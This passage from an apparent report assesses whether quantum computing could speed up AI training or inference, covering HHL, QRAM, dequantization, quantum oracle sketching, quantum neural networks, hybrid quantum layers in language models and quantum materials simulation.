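Searching directly for a network's weights quickly gives a large enough N, since just 87 weights, each either on or off, have more than 10²⁶ possible settings. But classical training uses gradient descent, which calculates which direction reduces the error and moves every weight a little that way. A quantum search would have to beat gradient descent, which is much harder than beating a method that tries settings one by one. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by choosing actions, Grover's algorithm could speed up the choice,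 but only with more than 10²⁰ possible actions.

### Solving linear equations with HHL

Most of the proposals with exponential speedups build on HHL, an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns.

The equations 3x + y = 1 and x + 3y = 0 have the solution x = 3/8 and y = −1/8. Their matrix of coefficients stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 2, without turning either. These vectors are called eigenvectors, and the factors are their eigenvalues. The right-hand side, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Dividing the first part by 4 and the second by 2 and adding the results gives the solution, and HHL does the same with amplitudes.

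1. Load b into the amplitudes of a quantum state. A million numbers fit into 20 qubits.
2. Use the quantum Fourier transform to write the eigenvalue of each component into some extra qubits.
3. Rotate one more qubit by an angle that depends on the eigenvalue, so that each component shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by its eigenvalue.
4. Undo step 2 and measure the rotated qubit. One result means that the remaining amplitudes are proportional to the solution. The other means starting again.

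In the example, the final amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1, so reading the qubit gives 0 with a probability of 90 per cent and 1 with a probability of 10 per cent. A single reading reveals very little about the solution, and even many readings of this kind would not show that y is negative.

Improved versions of HHL take about s × κ × log n steps, apart from smaller factors. Here s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of A, and κ, the condition number, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest (ignoring signs). A standard classical method takes about s × κ × n steps. Gundlach and colleagues list four conditions for an exponential advantage, which they take from Scott Aaronson:

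- The computer must be able to load b quickly, and look up entries of A quickly too.
- The matrix must be sparse, with very few non-zero entries per row.
- The condition number must grow very slowly with n. Otherwise, dividing by the smallest eigenvalues leaves most of the state so small that step 4 usually fails.
- The user must want only a few facts about the solution, since reading out all n numbers takes at least about n steps.

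Ordinary neural networks tend to violate these conditions. Newton's method could train a network in fewer rounds than gradient descent by using the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the error curves in every direction. The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, making it far too large to invert on a classical computer. HHL might help, but a quantum computer would still have to load and read out about a billion numbers in every round, and most of a typical Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, which makes the condition number enormous.

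Alexander Zlokapa, Hartmut Neven and Seth Lloyd proposed a method that partly avoids the readout problem. Very wide networks behave like a simpler model whose predictions come from solving a single system of linear equations, with one equation per training example. HHL could solve that system in time proportional to log n for n examples. The three researchers checked that the conditions hold for MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. But the method gives the trained network's answer to a question, not its weights, so nobody could run the network on ordinary chips afterwards.

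Clustering is more promising. Developers group similar documents to remove duplicates and choose better training data, and a quantum method called q-means could do this in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of data points. With a slowdown of 10¹³, q-means breaks even at about 5 × 10¹⁴ points. Language-model datasets contain about 10¹³ tokens, so if they doubled every year, they would reach that number in under six years. This estimate is too optimistic because developers cluster documents, which are far fewer than tokens. The data must also fall into clearly separate groups and be stored in quantum-readable memory.

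### QRAM

That memory is called QRAM. Given a superposition of addresses, it returns the matching superposition of stored values in one operation. The leading design, the bucket brigade, is a binary tree of switches called routers, with the data at the ends of the branches. The address qubits set the routers along the way, and another qubit then travels down, picks up the value and returns. For eight values, the tree has three layers and seven routers. For a trillion values, it has only 40 layers, so a look-up could be fast. But it needs about a trillion routers.

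A look-up in ordinary memory only has to go down one branch, but a QRAM look-up on a superposition of all addresses involves every branch at once. If any router leaks information about which address the computer is reading, the superposition collapses. In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) distinguish two ways of preventing this.

"Active" QRAM corrects errors in every router, so it needs classical control hardware in proportion to the size of its memory. Jaques and Rattew point out that this hardware could often solve the problem by itself. Suppose a matrix has a million rows with ten non-zero entries each. An error-corrected QRAM for its ten million entries would need roughly ten million small classical processors. These processors could multiply the matrix by a vector directly. Each would do one multiplication, and together they would add up the ten products in every row in four rounds.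 This would take about as long as one QRAM look-up, in which a signal passes through 24 layers of routers.

Jaques and Rattew prove that this argument applies to a wide range of linear algebra. The quantum algorithm needs at least k look-ups for a task that takes the classical processors about k matrix multiplications, so its advantage disappears. They find one exception, for sparse matrices, which depends on assuming that long wires are expensive but signals cross them instantly. They consider that assumption the least realistic of those they tried.

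"Passive" QRAM would work without outside control, as light passes through a lens. It wouldn't need all those processors, but nobody could correct errors during a look-up, so every component would have to be nearly perfect. Jaques and Rattew conclude that passive QRAM that uses few resources is unlikely with any existing design. They acknowledge that their objections matter less for memories of around a million bits, which is far less than the 16 trillion bits needed to store a trillion 16-bit parameters.

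QRAM experiments still involve only a few bits. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory*, built devices that read four and eight classical bits on a superconducting chip. The best fidelities were about 0.80 for four bits and 0.60 for eight, and the team reached 0.80 only by discarding runs in which a router showed an error. But the experiment supported a claim by QRAM's proponents that errors on one branch do little harm to look-ups on another. An error in the branch being read reduced the fidelity about twelve times as much as an error elsewhere.

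In the team's simulations of up to nine layers, the error rate needed for a given fidelity was roughly inversely proportional to the 2.7th power of the number of layers. If that trend continued, a 40-layer memory would need gates about a thousand times more accurate than those in a three-layer one, which is difficult but easier than building a trillion routers.

Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues found a way to use an imperfect QRAM in an error-corrected computer (*A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM*, 2025). They cite an estimate that reading an 8-gigabyte memory with a fully error-corrected circuit would take quadrillions of physical qubits. In their method, the noisy memory only prepares special states. The main computer purifies these states and uses them up to perform look-ups, much as it uses magic states to perform Toffoli gates.

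Each time the quantum computer uses one, the addresses in the look-up come out scrambled in a random but known way. The computer repairs this with another look-up in an altered table, which may need another repair, and so on. For a trillion entries, this can take 40 rounds, and a classical computer has to rewrite the whole table in each round. Dalzell and colleagues show that the rewriting is about as hard as multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, and a classical computer that can do such multiplications can often solve the machine-learning problem by itself. Their method gets round a proof by Jaques and Rattew that had ruled out simpler versions, but it is still open to the objection that the supporting classical hardware could do the job alone.

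### Loading a trillion parameters

Without QRAM, a quantum computer has to load the data gate by gate. Hoefler and colleagues assume their hypothetical machine needs only one gate per bit. With its 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond gates, it can load 10,000 ÷ 0.00001 = 10⁹ bits per second, or 1 Gbit/s, compared with 10,000 Gbit/s for a classical chip.

A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The classical chip reads them in 1.6 seconds and the quantum computer in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. In that time, an H100 at its top speed could do the arithmetic to run this model on about 8 million tokens. An algorithm that read the parameters a thousand times would take six months just to load them. Hoefler and colleagues therefore expect quantum computers to be useful for long calculations on small amounts of data.

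*Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for running a trained network on a quantum computer. (Rattew also co-wrote the critique of QRAM.) Earlier proposals measured the quantum state after each layer and reloaded the results for the next, which removed much of the speedup. The new method keeps the intermediate results in superposition until the end, then returns one sample from the network's output, such as a label for an image. A language model could use the same kind of output, since it generates text by sampling one token at a time.

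The speedup depends on what QRAM holds. If it holds both the inputs and the weights, the running time grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size. If it holds only the weights, the speedup over an exact classical calculation is quartic, and with no QRAM it is quadratic. The quartic and quadratic speedups apply only to shallow networks with a special structure.

Depth is a problem even with ideal QRAM, because each layer multiplies the bound on the running time by another polylogarithmic factor. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of 3,072 is about 12. Even if each layer multiplied the running time by only 12, four layers would multiply it by about 20,000 and ten layers by about 60 billion. Modern language models have dozens of layers or more. The method therefore shows that a quantum computer could run a multilayer network without stopping to measure,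 but it is not practical for deep networks.

### When classical algorithms get the same data access

Some exponential speedups would disappear even if QRAM were practical. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed to be exponentially faster than any classical one. It uses a large table of customers and products, and assumes that people's tastes follow a few common patterns. The table is then close to a "low-rank" matrix, one that a small number of typical rows can describe. The algorithm outputs one product that a given customer will probably like.

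The quantum algorithm needs its data stored so that it can quickly prepare a state with amplitudes proportional to a customer's ratings. Ewin Tang noticed in 2018 that a similar data structure helps a classical computer. If a customer rates four products 1, 2, 2 and 4, the structure stores the squares of the ratings (1, 4, 4 and 16), the sums of neighbouring pairs of squares (5 and 20), and the total (25).

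To pick a product at random, a classical program chooses the second pair with probability 20/25 and then the fourth product with probability 16/20, so it picks that product 64 per cent of the time. Measuring a quantum state with these amplitudes would give the same probabilities. The classical program needs two choices for four products and only 20 for a million.

Tang showed that sampling this way finds the most important rows and columns, and that a small sample of them is enough to approximate a low-rank table. The classical program can then make a recommendation in polylogarithmic time too. The exponential speedup had come from comparing a quantum algorithm that was given specially prepared data with classical algorithms that weren't. Researchers call this kind of result dequantization.

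A smaller quantum advantage is still possible after dequantization. For one general family of problems, Jaques and Rattew report that the quantum algorithm needs about k look-ups where the best classical method takes about k⁹ steps. For k = 10, that is about 10 look-ups compared with a billion steps. The classical methods generally fail when the matrix is sparse but not low-rank, so an exponential speedup remains possible in that case. But all of these advantages require either QRAM that uses few resources or data that the computer can calculate instead of looking up.

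### Gradient descent as one system of equations

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a version of HHL for the training itself. HHL solves only linear equations, but the corrections in gradient descent usually depend on the parameters in a non-linear way. The paper therefore uses Carleman linearization, which treats the powers of each parameter, and the products of different parameters, as separate variables.

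For example, suppose a network has one parameter, u, and each training step replaces it with 0.9u − 0.1u². Writing v for u² turns this rule into 0.9u − 0.1v, which is linear. Squaring the original rule shows that each step replaces v with 0.81v plus terms in u³ and u⁴. The method drops those terms, so the rule for v is also linear. Starting from u = 0.5 and v = 0.25, the linear rules give u = 0.3623 after two steps, while the original rule gives 0.3644. Adding u³ as a third variable would reduce the error.

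The method then treats the variables at every training step as unknowns in one large system of equations that links each step to the next, and solves for all the steps at once. For n parameters and T training steps, the running time grows in proportion to T, or T² under weaker conditions, and only polylogarithmically in n.

This requires a small learning rate and training that is "dissipative", meaning that small errors shrink with each step, as they do in the example. If each step multiplied u by 1.1 instead of 0.9, the dropped terms would matter more and more. The network must also be sparse, with nearly all its weights at zero, because the computer has to load the weights at the start and read them at the end. In return, the method doesn't need QRAM.

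Liu and colleagues tested these conditions on ordinary computers. They took an image classifier with 7 million parameters, kept the largest 10 per cent of its weights and continued training. Their estimate of the error fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore proposed reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps, which reduced the accuracy. For a network with 103 million parameters, they checked the conditions only immediately after removing the small weights.

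The tests support the claim that early training is mostly dissipative, but they don't measure speed. The theory also requires the number of non-zero weights to stay roughly constant as the network grows, whereas the tests kept ten per cent of the weights, a number that grows with the network.

### Testing the proposal from end to end

Wolf and colleagues estimated how many seconds this method would take for 100 training steps and 100 non-zero weights. They made three comparisons, each including more of the work than the last.

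| Work included | Classical competitor | Break-even parameters | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | Classical solver for the same equations | 10³ | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
| Loading, solving and reading out | Classical solver for the same equations | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The whole training process | Ordinary gradient descent | over 10²⁰ | over 10¹⁹ seconds |

Readout causes most of the increase in time. Each measurement destroys the state, so the computer has to solve the equations again before the next one. The readout method that Liu and colleagues chose takes about r³/ε² runs to recover r weights with an error ε. For 100 weights and an error of 0.01, that is 10¹⁰ runs, which increases the time from 10⁹ seconds to 10¹⁹ seconds.

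To set up the equations for the quantum method, a classical computer has to calculate the gradient once, which takes time proportional to the number of parameters. Ordinary training calculates it 100 times in 100 steps, so the quantum method also can't be more than about 100 times faster over those steps, however large the network is.

Wolf and colleagues also varied the number of non-zero weights. If 10 per cent of the weights are non-zero, the quantum method never becomes faster than the classical solver once readout is included. The method keeps its advantage as networks grow only if the number of non-zero weights increases more slowly than the fifth root of the number of parameters. The fifth root of a trillion is about 250, and a trillion-parameter model with only 250 non-zero weights would be useless.

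Some of their assumptions are too pessimistic about quantum computing. They calculated the time for an older solver because it was the only one with a published estimate for error-corrected hardware. Its running time grows with κ²/ε², but Liu and colleagues had in mind a newer solver whose running time grows with κ × log(1/ε). With Wolf and colleagues' values of κ = 202 and ε = 0.01, the newer solver would be about 400,000 times faster, ignoring constants, but would still take at least 700,000 years. If a better readout method also needed only r/ε² runs, the time would fall by another factor of 10,000, to at least 70 years for 100 weights.

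Other assumptions favor the quantum method far too much. Each T gate takes 10 nanoseconds, although the earlier estimate for the comparable Toffoli gate was 170 microseconds, or 17,000 times as long. The calculation also ignores failed runs and the resources needed to produce magic states. The classical computer used for comparison is a single processor that does 10⁹ operations per second, about a millionth of an H100's speed. With an H100 instead, the network would have to be about a million times larger before the quantum method broke even. The exact break-even point is therefore very uncertain, but correcting the assumptions in both directions would not make the method practical.

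### How robust is the forecast?

Gundlach and colleagues projected trends in the number, accuracy and speed of superconducting qubits to estimate when each quantum algorithm would first beat a classical one of the same cost. They varied the growth rates one at a time and multiplied the running times by factors from 0.001 to 10,000. For matrix multiplication, the date stayed after 2050 in almost every case.

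Faster gates made the most difference to matrix multiplication. Faster growth in the number of qubits hardly mattered, because these algorithms need few qubits in theory and reach the model's one-month time limit before they run out of qubits. Allowing for slower quantum algorithms considerably delayed the date for Grover's search. The forecasts for algorithms with exponential speedups are less informative, because the model assumes that QRAM exists and that the data meet the algorithm's conditions.

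Gundlach and colleagues also give reasons why their forecast could be wrong. They had too little data on photonic quantum computers to include them, and GPU progress might stall in the 2030s, which would give quantum computers time to catch up. But even if GPUs stopped improving today and the number of quantum operations per dollar doubled every year, closing the 600-million-fold gap for matrices the size of Llama's would take 29 years.

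Their other main reason for doubt is that researchers can't yet test their ideas on large quantum computers, and could find algorithms faster once they can. Quantum chemistry supports this view, because better algorithms have already cut the estimated work there by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary neural networks leave less room for such gains, because no algorithm can produce the N² entries of a matrix in fewer than N² steps. A much larger speedup would probably have to come from models that avoid writing out these matrices.

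## Could quantum computers learn from data in other ways?

Quantum computers could save memory in machine learning even where they save no time. The best evidence is *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026), which proves that a small quantum computer can learn certain simple models from a stream of data, while a classical machine needs exponentially more memory to learn them from the same stream. The proof needs no QRAM and no unproved assumption about the limits of classical computers. But the quantum computer still has to read all the data, and the models are far simpler than a neural network, so the result would add little to the supply of AI compute.

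### Building a look-up from passing samples

Most quantum algorithms for data need to look up many entries in superposition, as the Deutsch–Jozsa example did when it flipped the sign of an amplitude for every 1 in its table. Computer scientists call such a look-up an "oracle". QRAM would store the whole table for these look-ups. Zhao and colleagues' method, quantum oracle sketching, produces the same sign flips from random samples without storing the table. Each sample gives one position in the table and the bit at that position.

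1. The computer starts with a superposition of all N positions.
2. A sample arrives. If its bit is 1, the computer rotates the amplitude of that position by a small angle. (Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they can turn gradually from positive to negative.) If the bit is 0, it does nothing.
3. The computer discards the sample and takes the next one.
4. After M samples, each position has come up about M/N times. The angle is 180° × N/M, so the rotations at every position that holds a 1 add up to about 180 degrees, which is a sign flip.

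With four entries and 400 samples, each rotation is 1.8 degrees, and each position comes up about 100 times. That count typically varies by about 9 by chance, which puts the total rotation off by about 16 degrees. With 40,000 samples, it is off by only about 1.6 degrees. Errors in the two directions partly cancel, so the error in the look-up depends on the square of the error in the angle, and is proportional to N/M for N entries and M samples. For rotations in general, the error would be proportional to N²/M, and the number of samples needed would remove any advantage. The method avoids this because rotations at different positions do not affect each other.

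Each look-up uses its own samples, and the more look-ups an algorithm makes, the more accurate each one must be. For Q look-ups and a total error of ε, the number of samples is proportional to NQ²/ε, so ten times as many look-ups require a hundred times as many samples. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* describes this requirement as fundamental to the method, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid it.

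They extend the technique from bits to vectors and matrices. An algorithm related to HHL then uses the look-ups to prepare a state whose amplitudes are the weights of a trained model. Measuring many copies of that state gives a short classical summary, which an ordinary computer can use to label new examples.

### What the theorem proves

The main example is a linear classifier. To judge film reviews, it gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose there are N reviews and D different words. A quantum computer can learn to label new reviews from about N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its size only has to grow as a power of log D. A classical machine can't do this with the same samples if its memory grows no faster than a fixed power of D below one, such as D^0.99. If the reviews keep changing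 but the rule behind them doesn't, a classical machine with too little memory needs more samples than any fixed power of N. The data must meet conditions like those for HHL, and the new review must not be too close to the boundary between positive and negative.

The limit on classical machines comes from counting bits. Zhao and colleagues construct data that require a machine to combine information from different blocks of N samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so over M samples it carries at most about S × M/N bits. If the problem takes C classical look-ups, this total must be at least C. The quantum computer uses about NQ² samples, so a classical machine given the same number needs at least about C/Q² bits of memory.

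For Grover's search, C is about N and Q is about √N, so C/Q² is about 1 and the argument gives no saving. The saving is exponential for the Forrelation problem, where the task is to determine how closely one table matches the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can do this with a constant number of look-ups, while a classical computer needs nearly N.

Dequantization can't overturn this theorem, because the theorem covers every classical method that works on all data meeting its conditions. But the proof relies on specially constructed data, and ordinary film reviews may be much easier for classical methods to handle. A classical method that needs little memory on ordinary data would remove the practical quantum advantage without contradicting the theorem.

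### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving on real data, including film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and the gene activity of about 68,000 blood cells. For each data set, they trained a linear classifier and found the first principal component, the single direction along which the examples differ most. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, the quantum method used about a million times less memory than methods that store the whole data set. It used about ten thousand times less memory than classical streaming methods, which also discard each sample.

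The number of qubits for the classifier is

2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3,

with each logarithm rounded up, where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of the data. For 50,000 reviews, 400,000 words and s = 30,000, that is 58 qubits. Doubling all three numbers adds only three qubits. A classical streaming method keeps one weight per word, so its memory doubles from 400,000 numbers to 800,000. It can save memory by merging words at random, but that lowers its accuracy. More sophisticated streaming methods, which track the most informative words, raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes and by only 0.2 points at the largest.

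In these tests, the researchers solved each problem exactly on a classical computer. They did not use a quantum computer or simulate the quantum circuits, relying instead on their proof that the quantum method would reach the same answer with enough samples and time. The tests therefore support the memory figures but provide no evidence about speed.

The memory saved is also small in absolute terms. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, or 0.3 per cent of an H100's memory. The comparison counts one logical qubit, with all its physical qubits, as equal to one stored number.

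### How much time would it take?

For a table of a million bits and a quantum algorithm that makes 100 look-ups with a total error of 10 per cent, NQ²/ε comes to 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constants. Recognising a 20-bit position takes about 20 Toffoli gates, or 3.4 milliseconds at 170 microseconds each, so processing the samples would take about 11 years. A classical computer could store the whole table in 125 kilobytes, and about 14 million random samples would cover nearly every entry.

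Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory may be faster in practice. They note that most of the operations can run in any order, so parallel hardware might shorten the running time dramatically, but they leave a full estimate to future work. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, a follow-up from September 2026, examines the number of samples, the repeated look-ups and how long the qubits must hold their state while data arrive. It also warns that preparing large classical inputs can take up most of the running time and cancel the expected advantage.

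The most dramatic claim about the method leaves out this problem. According to Rambler's *Теоретики доказали преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ*, Zhao said that about 300 logical qubits would outperform a classical machine built from all the atoms in the visible universe. The comparison would hold only if the data set had around 10⁸⁰ entries, because a classical machine with about as much memory as the data set can store it. The quantum computer would then have to read at least that many samples.

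Commentators have mostly treated the result as important but narrow. On Substack, amithagar calls it an advantage in compression instead of speed, and a significant one if it survives scrutiny. Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University told Rambler that it could help experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider, which discards most of its data for lack of memory. He also said that many AI tasks would stay in ordinary data centers.

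Theorists are extending the idea to data that arrives in random order. Some earlier quantum savings in memory depended on an unfavourable order and disappeared when the order was random. *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* (2026) and *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) both address this problem. The second also describes a version of decoded quantum interferometry for streams, in which a small quantum memory reaches approximations that a classical machine can't match without far more memory, even if it reads the data many times.

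A similar memory saving would be valuable for language models, since memory is the scarcest component of AI chips. But developers already train these models on batches of text that they discard after use, so the memory mostly holds the model and its intermediate results. The theorems cover linear equations, linear classifiers and principal components, and none shows how to shrink a network with many non-linear layers.

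### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

Quantum neural networks are an older approach that needs fewer qubits and no error correction. The input sets the angles of some rotations in a quantum circuit, other rotations have adjustable angles, and further gates entangle the qubits. The output is the average of repeated measurements. A classical computer changes the adjustable angles to reduce the error, as it would change the weights of an ordinary neural network.

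The simplest example of a trainable quantum circuit is a single qubit that starts at 0 and is turned by an angle θ. If a reading of 0 counts as +1 and a reading of 1 as −1, the average reading is cos θ. To find the slope of this average with respect to θ, the user measures the average at θ + 90° and θ − 90° and takes half the difference, which is exactly −sin θ. With this method, a circuit with a million angles needs two million averages for one training step, each measured over many runs, while an ordinary neural network gets all its slopes from one backward pass.

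A worse problem in larger circuits is that the slopes can become too small to measure in practice. Suppose each of n qubits turns by its own random angle, and the output is the product of all n readings. Its average is cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ, and the slope for the first angle is −sin θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ. The square of each factor averages ½, so the square of the slope averages 1/2ⁿ. For 50 qubits, the typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Distinguishing it from the random scatter of the readings takes about 10¹⁵ runs for a single angle, or 36 years at a million runs per second.

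Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep circuits with random angles generally behave this way. Researchers call the flat regions barren plateaus, and the slope there is too small to guide training. Shallow circuits and outputs that depend on only a few qubits avoid the problem. In the example, reading only the first qubit gives a slope of −sin θ₁ however many qubits there are. But a classical computer can then ignore the other qubits and calculate cos θ₁ directly. Researchers suspect that the restrictions that make a circuit trainable generally make it easy to simulate too.

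Small-scale results were also discouraging. In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld, of the quantum computing company Xanadu, compared 12 popular quantum models with standard classical ones on 160 small data sets. The classical models did better overall, and the quantum models often did as well or better with their entanglement removed.

### Small circuits inside language models

Experiments in 2026 put quantum circuits into much larger models, but the classical parts still do almost all the computation. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) modified Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. At one point in the model, the 4,096 numbers that represent a token are split into 1,024 groups of four, and each group sets the four amplitudes of a two-qubit circuit. Measuring the circuits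 loses the signs of the numbers, so a classical computer applies the signs of the inputs to the results.

The team trained the circuits on classical computers and left the rest of the model unchanged. Perplexity, which expresses uncertainty about the next token as roughly the number of equally likely options, fell from 8.877 to 8.752, or 1.4 per cent. An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place lowered it by 3.3 per cent but added 2,730 times as many parameters. The quantum version scored 69.5 per cent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 69.3 per cent for the original.

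Running the circuits for one complete text on a 156-qubit IBM machine took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, or roughly three minutes per token. The same calculation takes about 33,000 FLOP per token on an ordinary chip, which is one part in 500,000 of the whole model's arithmetic. Larger circuits would not yet work on this hardware. In a noise simulation with a smaller language model, going from two to three qubits per circuit raised the perplexity 35-fold and left the model unable to form sentences.

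Aizpurua and colleagues argue that larger circuits would represent large matrices compactly. A ten-qubit circuit with 2,000 adjustable angles produces a matrix that would otherwise take about 524,000 parameters to describe. However, a classical computer can store the same 2,000 angles and easily simulate ten qubits. The argument supports using quantum hardware only for circuits too large to simulate classically, and barren plateaus make those circuits harder to train.

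Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, replaced whole sections of Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. Their module has 32 separate eight-qubit circuits and 145,281 trainable parameters, about 90 per cent of which belong to a classical layer that processes the readings. It replaced eight of the model's 48 blocks, removing 16 per cent of the parameters, and perplexity rose by only 0.9 per cent on one test text. But those eight blocks are among the least important in the model. The team therefore also replaced a single, more important block, with these results:

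| Replacement | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.67 |
| Block removed, nothing in its place | 11.94 |
| Module without circuits or readout layer | 12.79 |
| Full quantum module | 9.31 |
| Quantum module without entanglement | 8.99 |
| Quantum module with fixed random angles | 9.08 |
| Classical network of the same size | 9.01 |

The module helps, since the model gets much worse without the circuits and their readout layer. But it works at least as well when the circuits are random or contain no entanglement, as Bowles and colleagues had found on small data sets. The versions with altered circuits were each trained only once or twice, and in a matching run the full module scored 9.23. The differences among the last four rows are therefore small, and they give no sign that quantum effects help. On IBM's machine, each token needed three batches of circuits, which took about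 a minute and a half each.

In smaller experiments, reported in *Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models*, Göğüş (2026) built models whose entire memory consists of four to eight qubits and trained them in simulation on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Ordinary quantum gates are reversible, so the models could not clear old text from memory until Göğüş added a step that discards information. The best version's uncertainty about the next character was equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely characters, compared with between four and five for a simple classical table of four-character sequences. Given the prompt "t wa", the version on IBM hardware continued with "r", an unprintable control character and "1".

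Syfullah and Khalil (2026), in *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?*, added simulated circuits of four and eight qubits to a model that answers questions about images, built on a language model with half a billion parameters. The best version scored 80.7 per cent, against 78.4 per cent for ordinary training of the whole model and 79.0 per cent for a classical method that needs less computing. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because that version was picked from many combinations, each trained only once, and scores on the test of about 1,100 examples have a standard error of 1.2 points. Quantum layers in other parts of the model reduced accuracy to little better than guessing.

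### Measured energy use

In *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models*, Knitter, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity used by a trapped-ion computer made by IonQ, where most of the team works. A classical model turned each film review into a list of numbers, and a quantum circuit with up to 18 qubits classified it. The circuit was right on 90.8 per cent of 250 reviews, compared with 89.6 per cent for a standard classical classifier. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the 1.2-point difference could be due to chance.

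In a separate test with 10 to 28 qubits, the quantum computer's energy use grew in proportion to the number of qubits, while that of a GPU simulating the same circuits grew exponentially. By extrapolation, the quantum computer would use less energy than the GPU from about 34 qubits. This break-even point matters only to someone who needs that circuit, since a developer who wants to classify reviews can use the standard classifier, which needs no simulation.

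The absolute energy use is high. By Knitter and colleagues' rough formula, processing one review takes at least 220 kilojoules with 18 qubits and 600 repetitions. An H100 GPU uses that much energy in about five minutes. In that time, at top speed, it could process about two million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. The accuracy result took 20,000 repetitions, 33 times as many as the energy test.

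### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a proven exponential advantage when the data are themselves quantum states, such as the state of a group of interacting atoms. Physicists usually measure such a state and analyse the readings on a classical computer, but each measurement destroys information that another would have revealed. For example, a measurement called Z shows whether a single qubit is 0 or 1, and one called X shows whether its two amplitudes have the same sign or opposite signs. Once Z has been measured, measuring X no longer reveals whether the signs matched.

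A quantum computer can hold two copies of the state and measure them together. Swapping the order of Z and X on one qubit introduces a minus sign, because XZ = −ZX. If each operation acts on both copies, the swap introduces two minus signs, which cancel. The computer can therefore measure the product of the two Z values and the product of the two X values in the same run. The average of each product is the square of the average for one copy, so repeated runs show the size of both single-copy averages, but not their signs.

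A state of n qubits has 4ⁿ quantities of this kind. With joint measurements, the number of copies needed to estimate all their sizes grows only in proportion to n. Sitan Chen, Jordan Cotler, Hsin-Yuan Huang and Jerry Li proved that without a quantum memory to hold one copy while the next arrives, the number grows exponentially with n, however much classical computing power is available. In 2022, Huang and colleagues demonstrated a large reduction in the number of copies needed, using up to 40 qubits on a Google chip without error correction.

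The advantage doesn't apply to text, because reading a sentence doesn't disturb it, and a classical computer can copy and examine it as often as necessary. Physicists and chemists can benefit if they can transfer quantum states from a sensor or a material into a quantum computer without measuring them first. The 2022 experiment avoided this difficult transfer by preparing its states on the same chip that analysed them.

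## Could quantum computers raise the supply of AI compute indirectly?

Quantum computers could add to AI compute without running neural networks, by helping engineers find better materials for transistors, memory, cooling or power equipment. The first gains in supply would probably arrive around 2040, because simulating one useful molecule takes about ten times as many gates as IBM's planned 2029 machine can run, and a new material can take a decade to reach mass-produced chips. AI is already improving both quantum computers and the classical methods that compete with them.

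### What a single run yields

The usual task is to find the lowest energy of a given arrangement of atoms. The quantum computer prepares an approximation of the electrons' lowest-energy state and simulates how it changes over time. The amplitude of a state with a definite energy rotates at a rate proportional to that energy, and a quantum Fourier transform extracts the rate. Making the result ten times as precise takes a run ten times as long. Each run gives one energy for one arrangement, and it is sometimes not the lowest, because the chance of getting the lowest energy depends on how closely the approximation resembles the true state.

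Chemists aim for an error of at most 1.6 millihartrees, which is 1 kilocalorie per mole. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature about fivefold.

McArdle and colleagues' 8-hour run for a molecule would need 2.2 million physical qubits, and their 14-year run for a solid material would need 2.8 billion. Both figures leave out the qubits in magic-state factories. Solids take more computation because a crystal repeats one small cell indefinitely, and the simulated piece must be large enough to behave like the whole crystal. *Fault-tolerant simulation of the electronic structure using Projector Augmented-Waves and Bloch orbitals* (Bhardwaj, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) gives a gate count that grows as the 3.5th power of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies the gates by about 11.

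An engineer needs many such runs. Following one chemical reaction can take tens or hundreds of arrangements, and a hundred runs of 8 hours take 33 days. Screening materials takes longer. *Screening strongly correlated materials in solid oxide cells with quantum simulation* (2026) considers devices that turn fuel into electricity, where the work for one run must be multiplied by the number of arrangements, the number of regions that need quantum treatment, and the rounds of adjustment between each region and its surroundings. With 20 arrangements, 3 regions and 10 rounds, one candidate material would need 600 runs, or 200 days at 8 hours each, though several machines could share the work.

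### Estimates from 2026

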